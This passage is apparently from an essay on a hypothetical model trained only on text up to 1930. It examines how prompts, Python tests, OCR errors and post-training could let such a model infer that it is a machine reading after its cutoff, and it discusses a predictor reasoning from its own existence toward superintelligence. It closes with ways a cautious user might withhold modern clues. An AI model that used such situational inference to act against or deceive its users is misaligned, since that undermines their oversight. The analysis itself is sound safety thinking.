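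The model would probably learn the most from its prompt. From a date such as 2026 or a few unknown words, it could tell that its reader lived after the cutoff. Talkie's programming test would reveal much more, because Python functions are exact instructions for handling letters and numbers, written in a notation too strict to be meant for a clerk. A model that had read about Babbage's Analytical Engine could recognise them as instructions for a machine. If it could also run programs and got back the result of a million multiplications, it would know that a fast computing machine existed.

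The corpus also contains clues. A human copyist would not write "^he people" for "the people", so a careful model might conclude that a machine had read the pages. That idea was plausible by 1930, because inventors had already built the optophone, which turned printed letters into musical tones for blind readers. Post-training would give the model evidence about itself, because it would learn to answer anyone on any subject. It might attribute the answers to a committee of scholars, but having read Butler and Čapek, it could also attribute them to a machine.

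These clues are strong evidence of fast calculating machines and weaker evidence of machines that write, but none of them shows that a malign superintelligence exists. However, a model that accepted that machines can write could work out by itself that superintelligence is possible. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes a few sentences and no experiments, so a model able to rediscover general relativity should be able to rediscover it easily. The warning that a predictor might reason from its own existence would then also apply to a model with a 1930 cutoff.

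However, a model could think of AI without believing that it exists. A 1930 model could also imagine cities on the moon and thought-reading by radio, and its training text would give it little reason to think writing machines were more likely. Without clues from the prompt, the model might treat AI as one of hundreds of speculations, each very unlikely. A cautious user could therefore work with the base model, leave out tools and modern dates, and write every request in the language of 1930. That would rule out most research that depends on data or simulation. Pure mathematics would be least affected, because a user can state many open problems in the notation of 1930 and check a proof without telling the model anything about the present.
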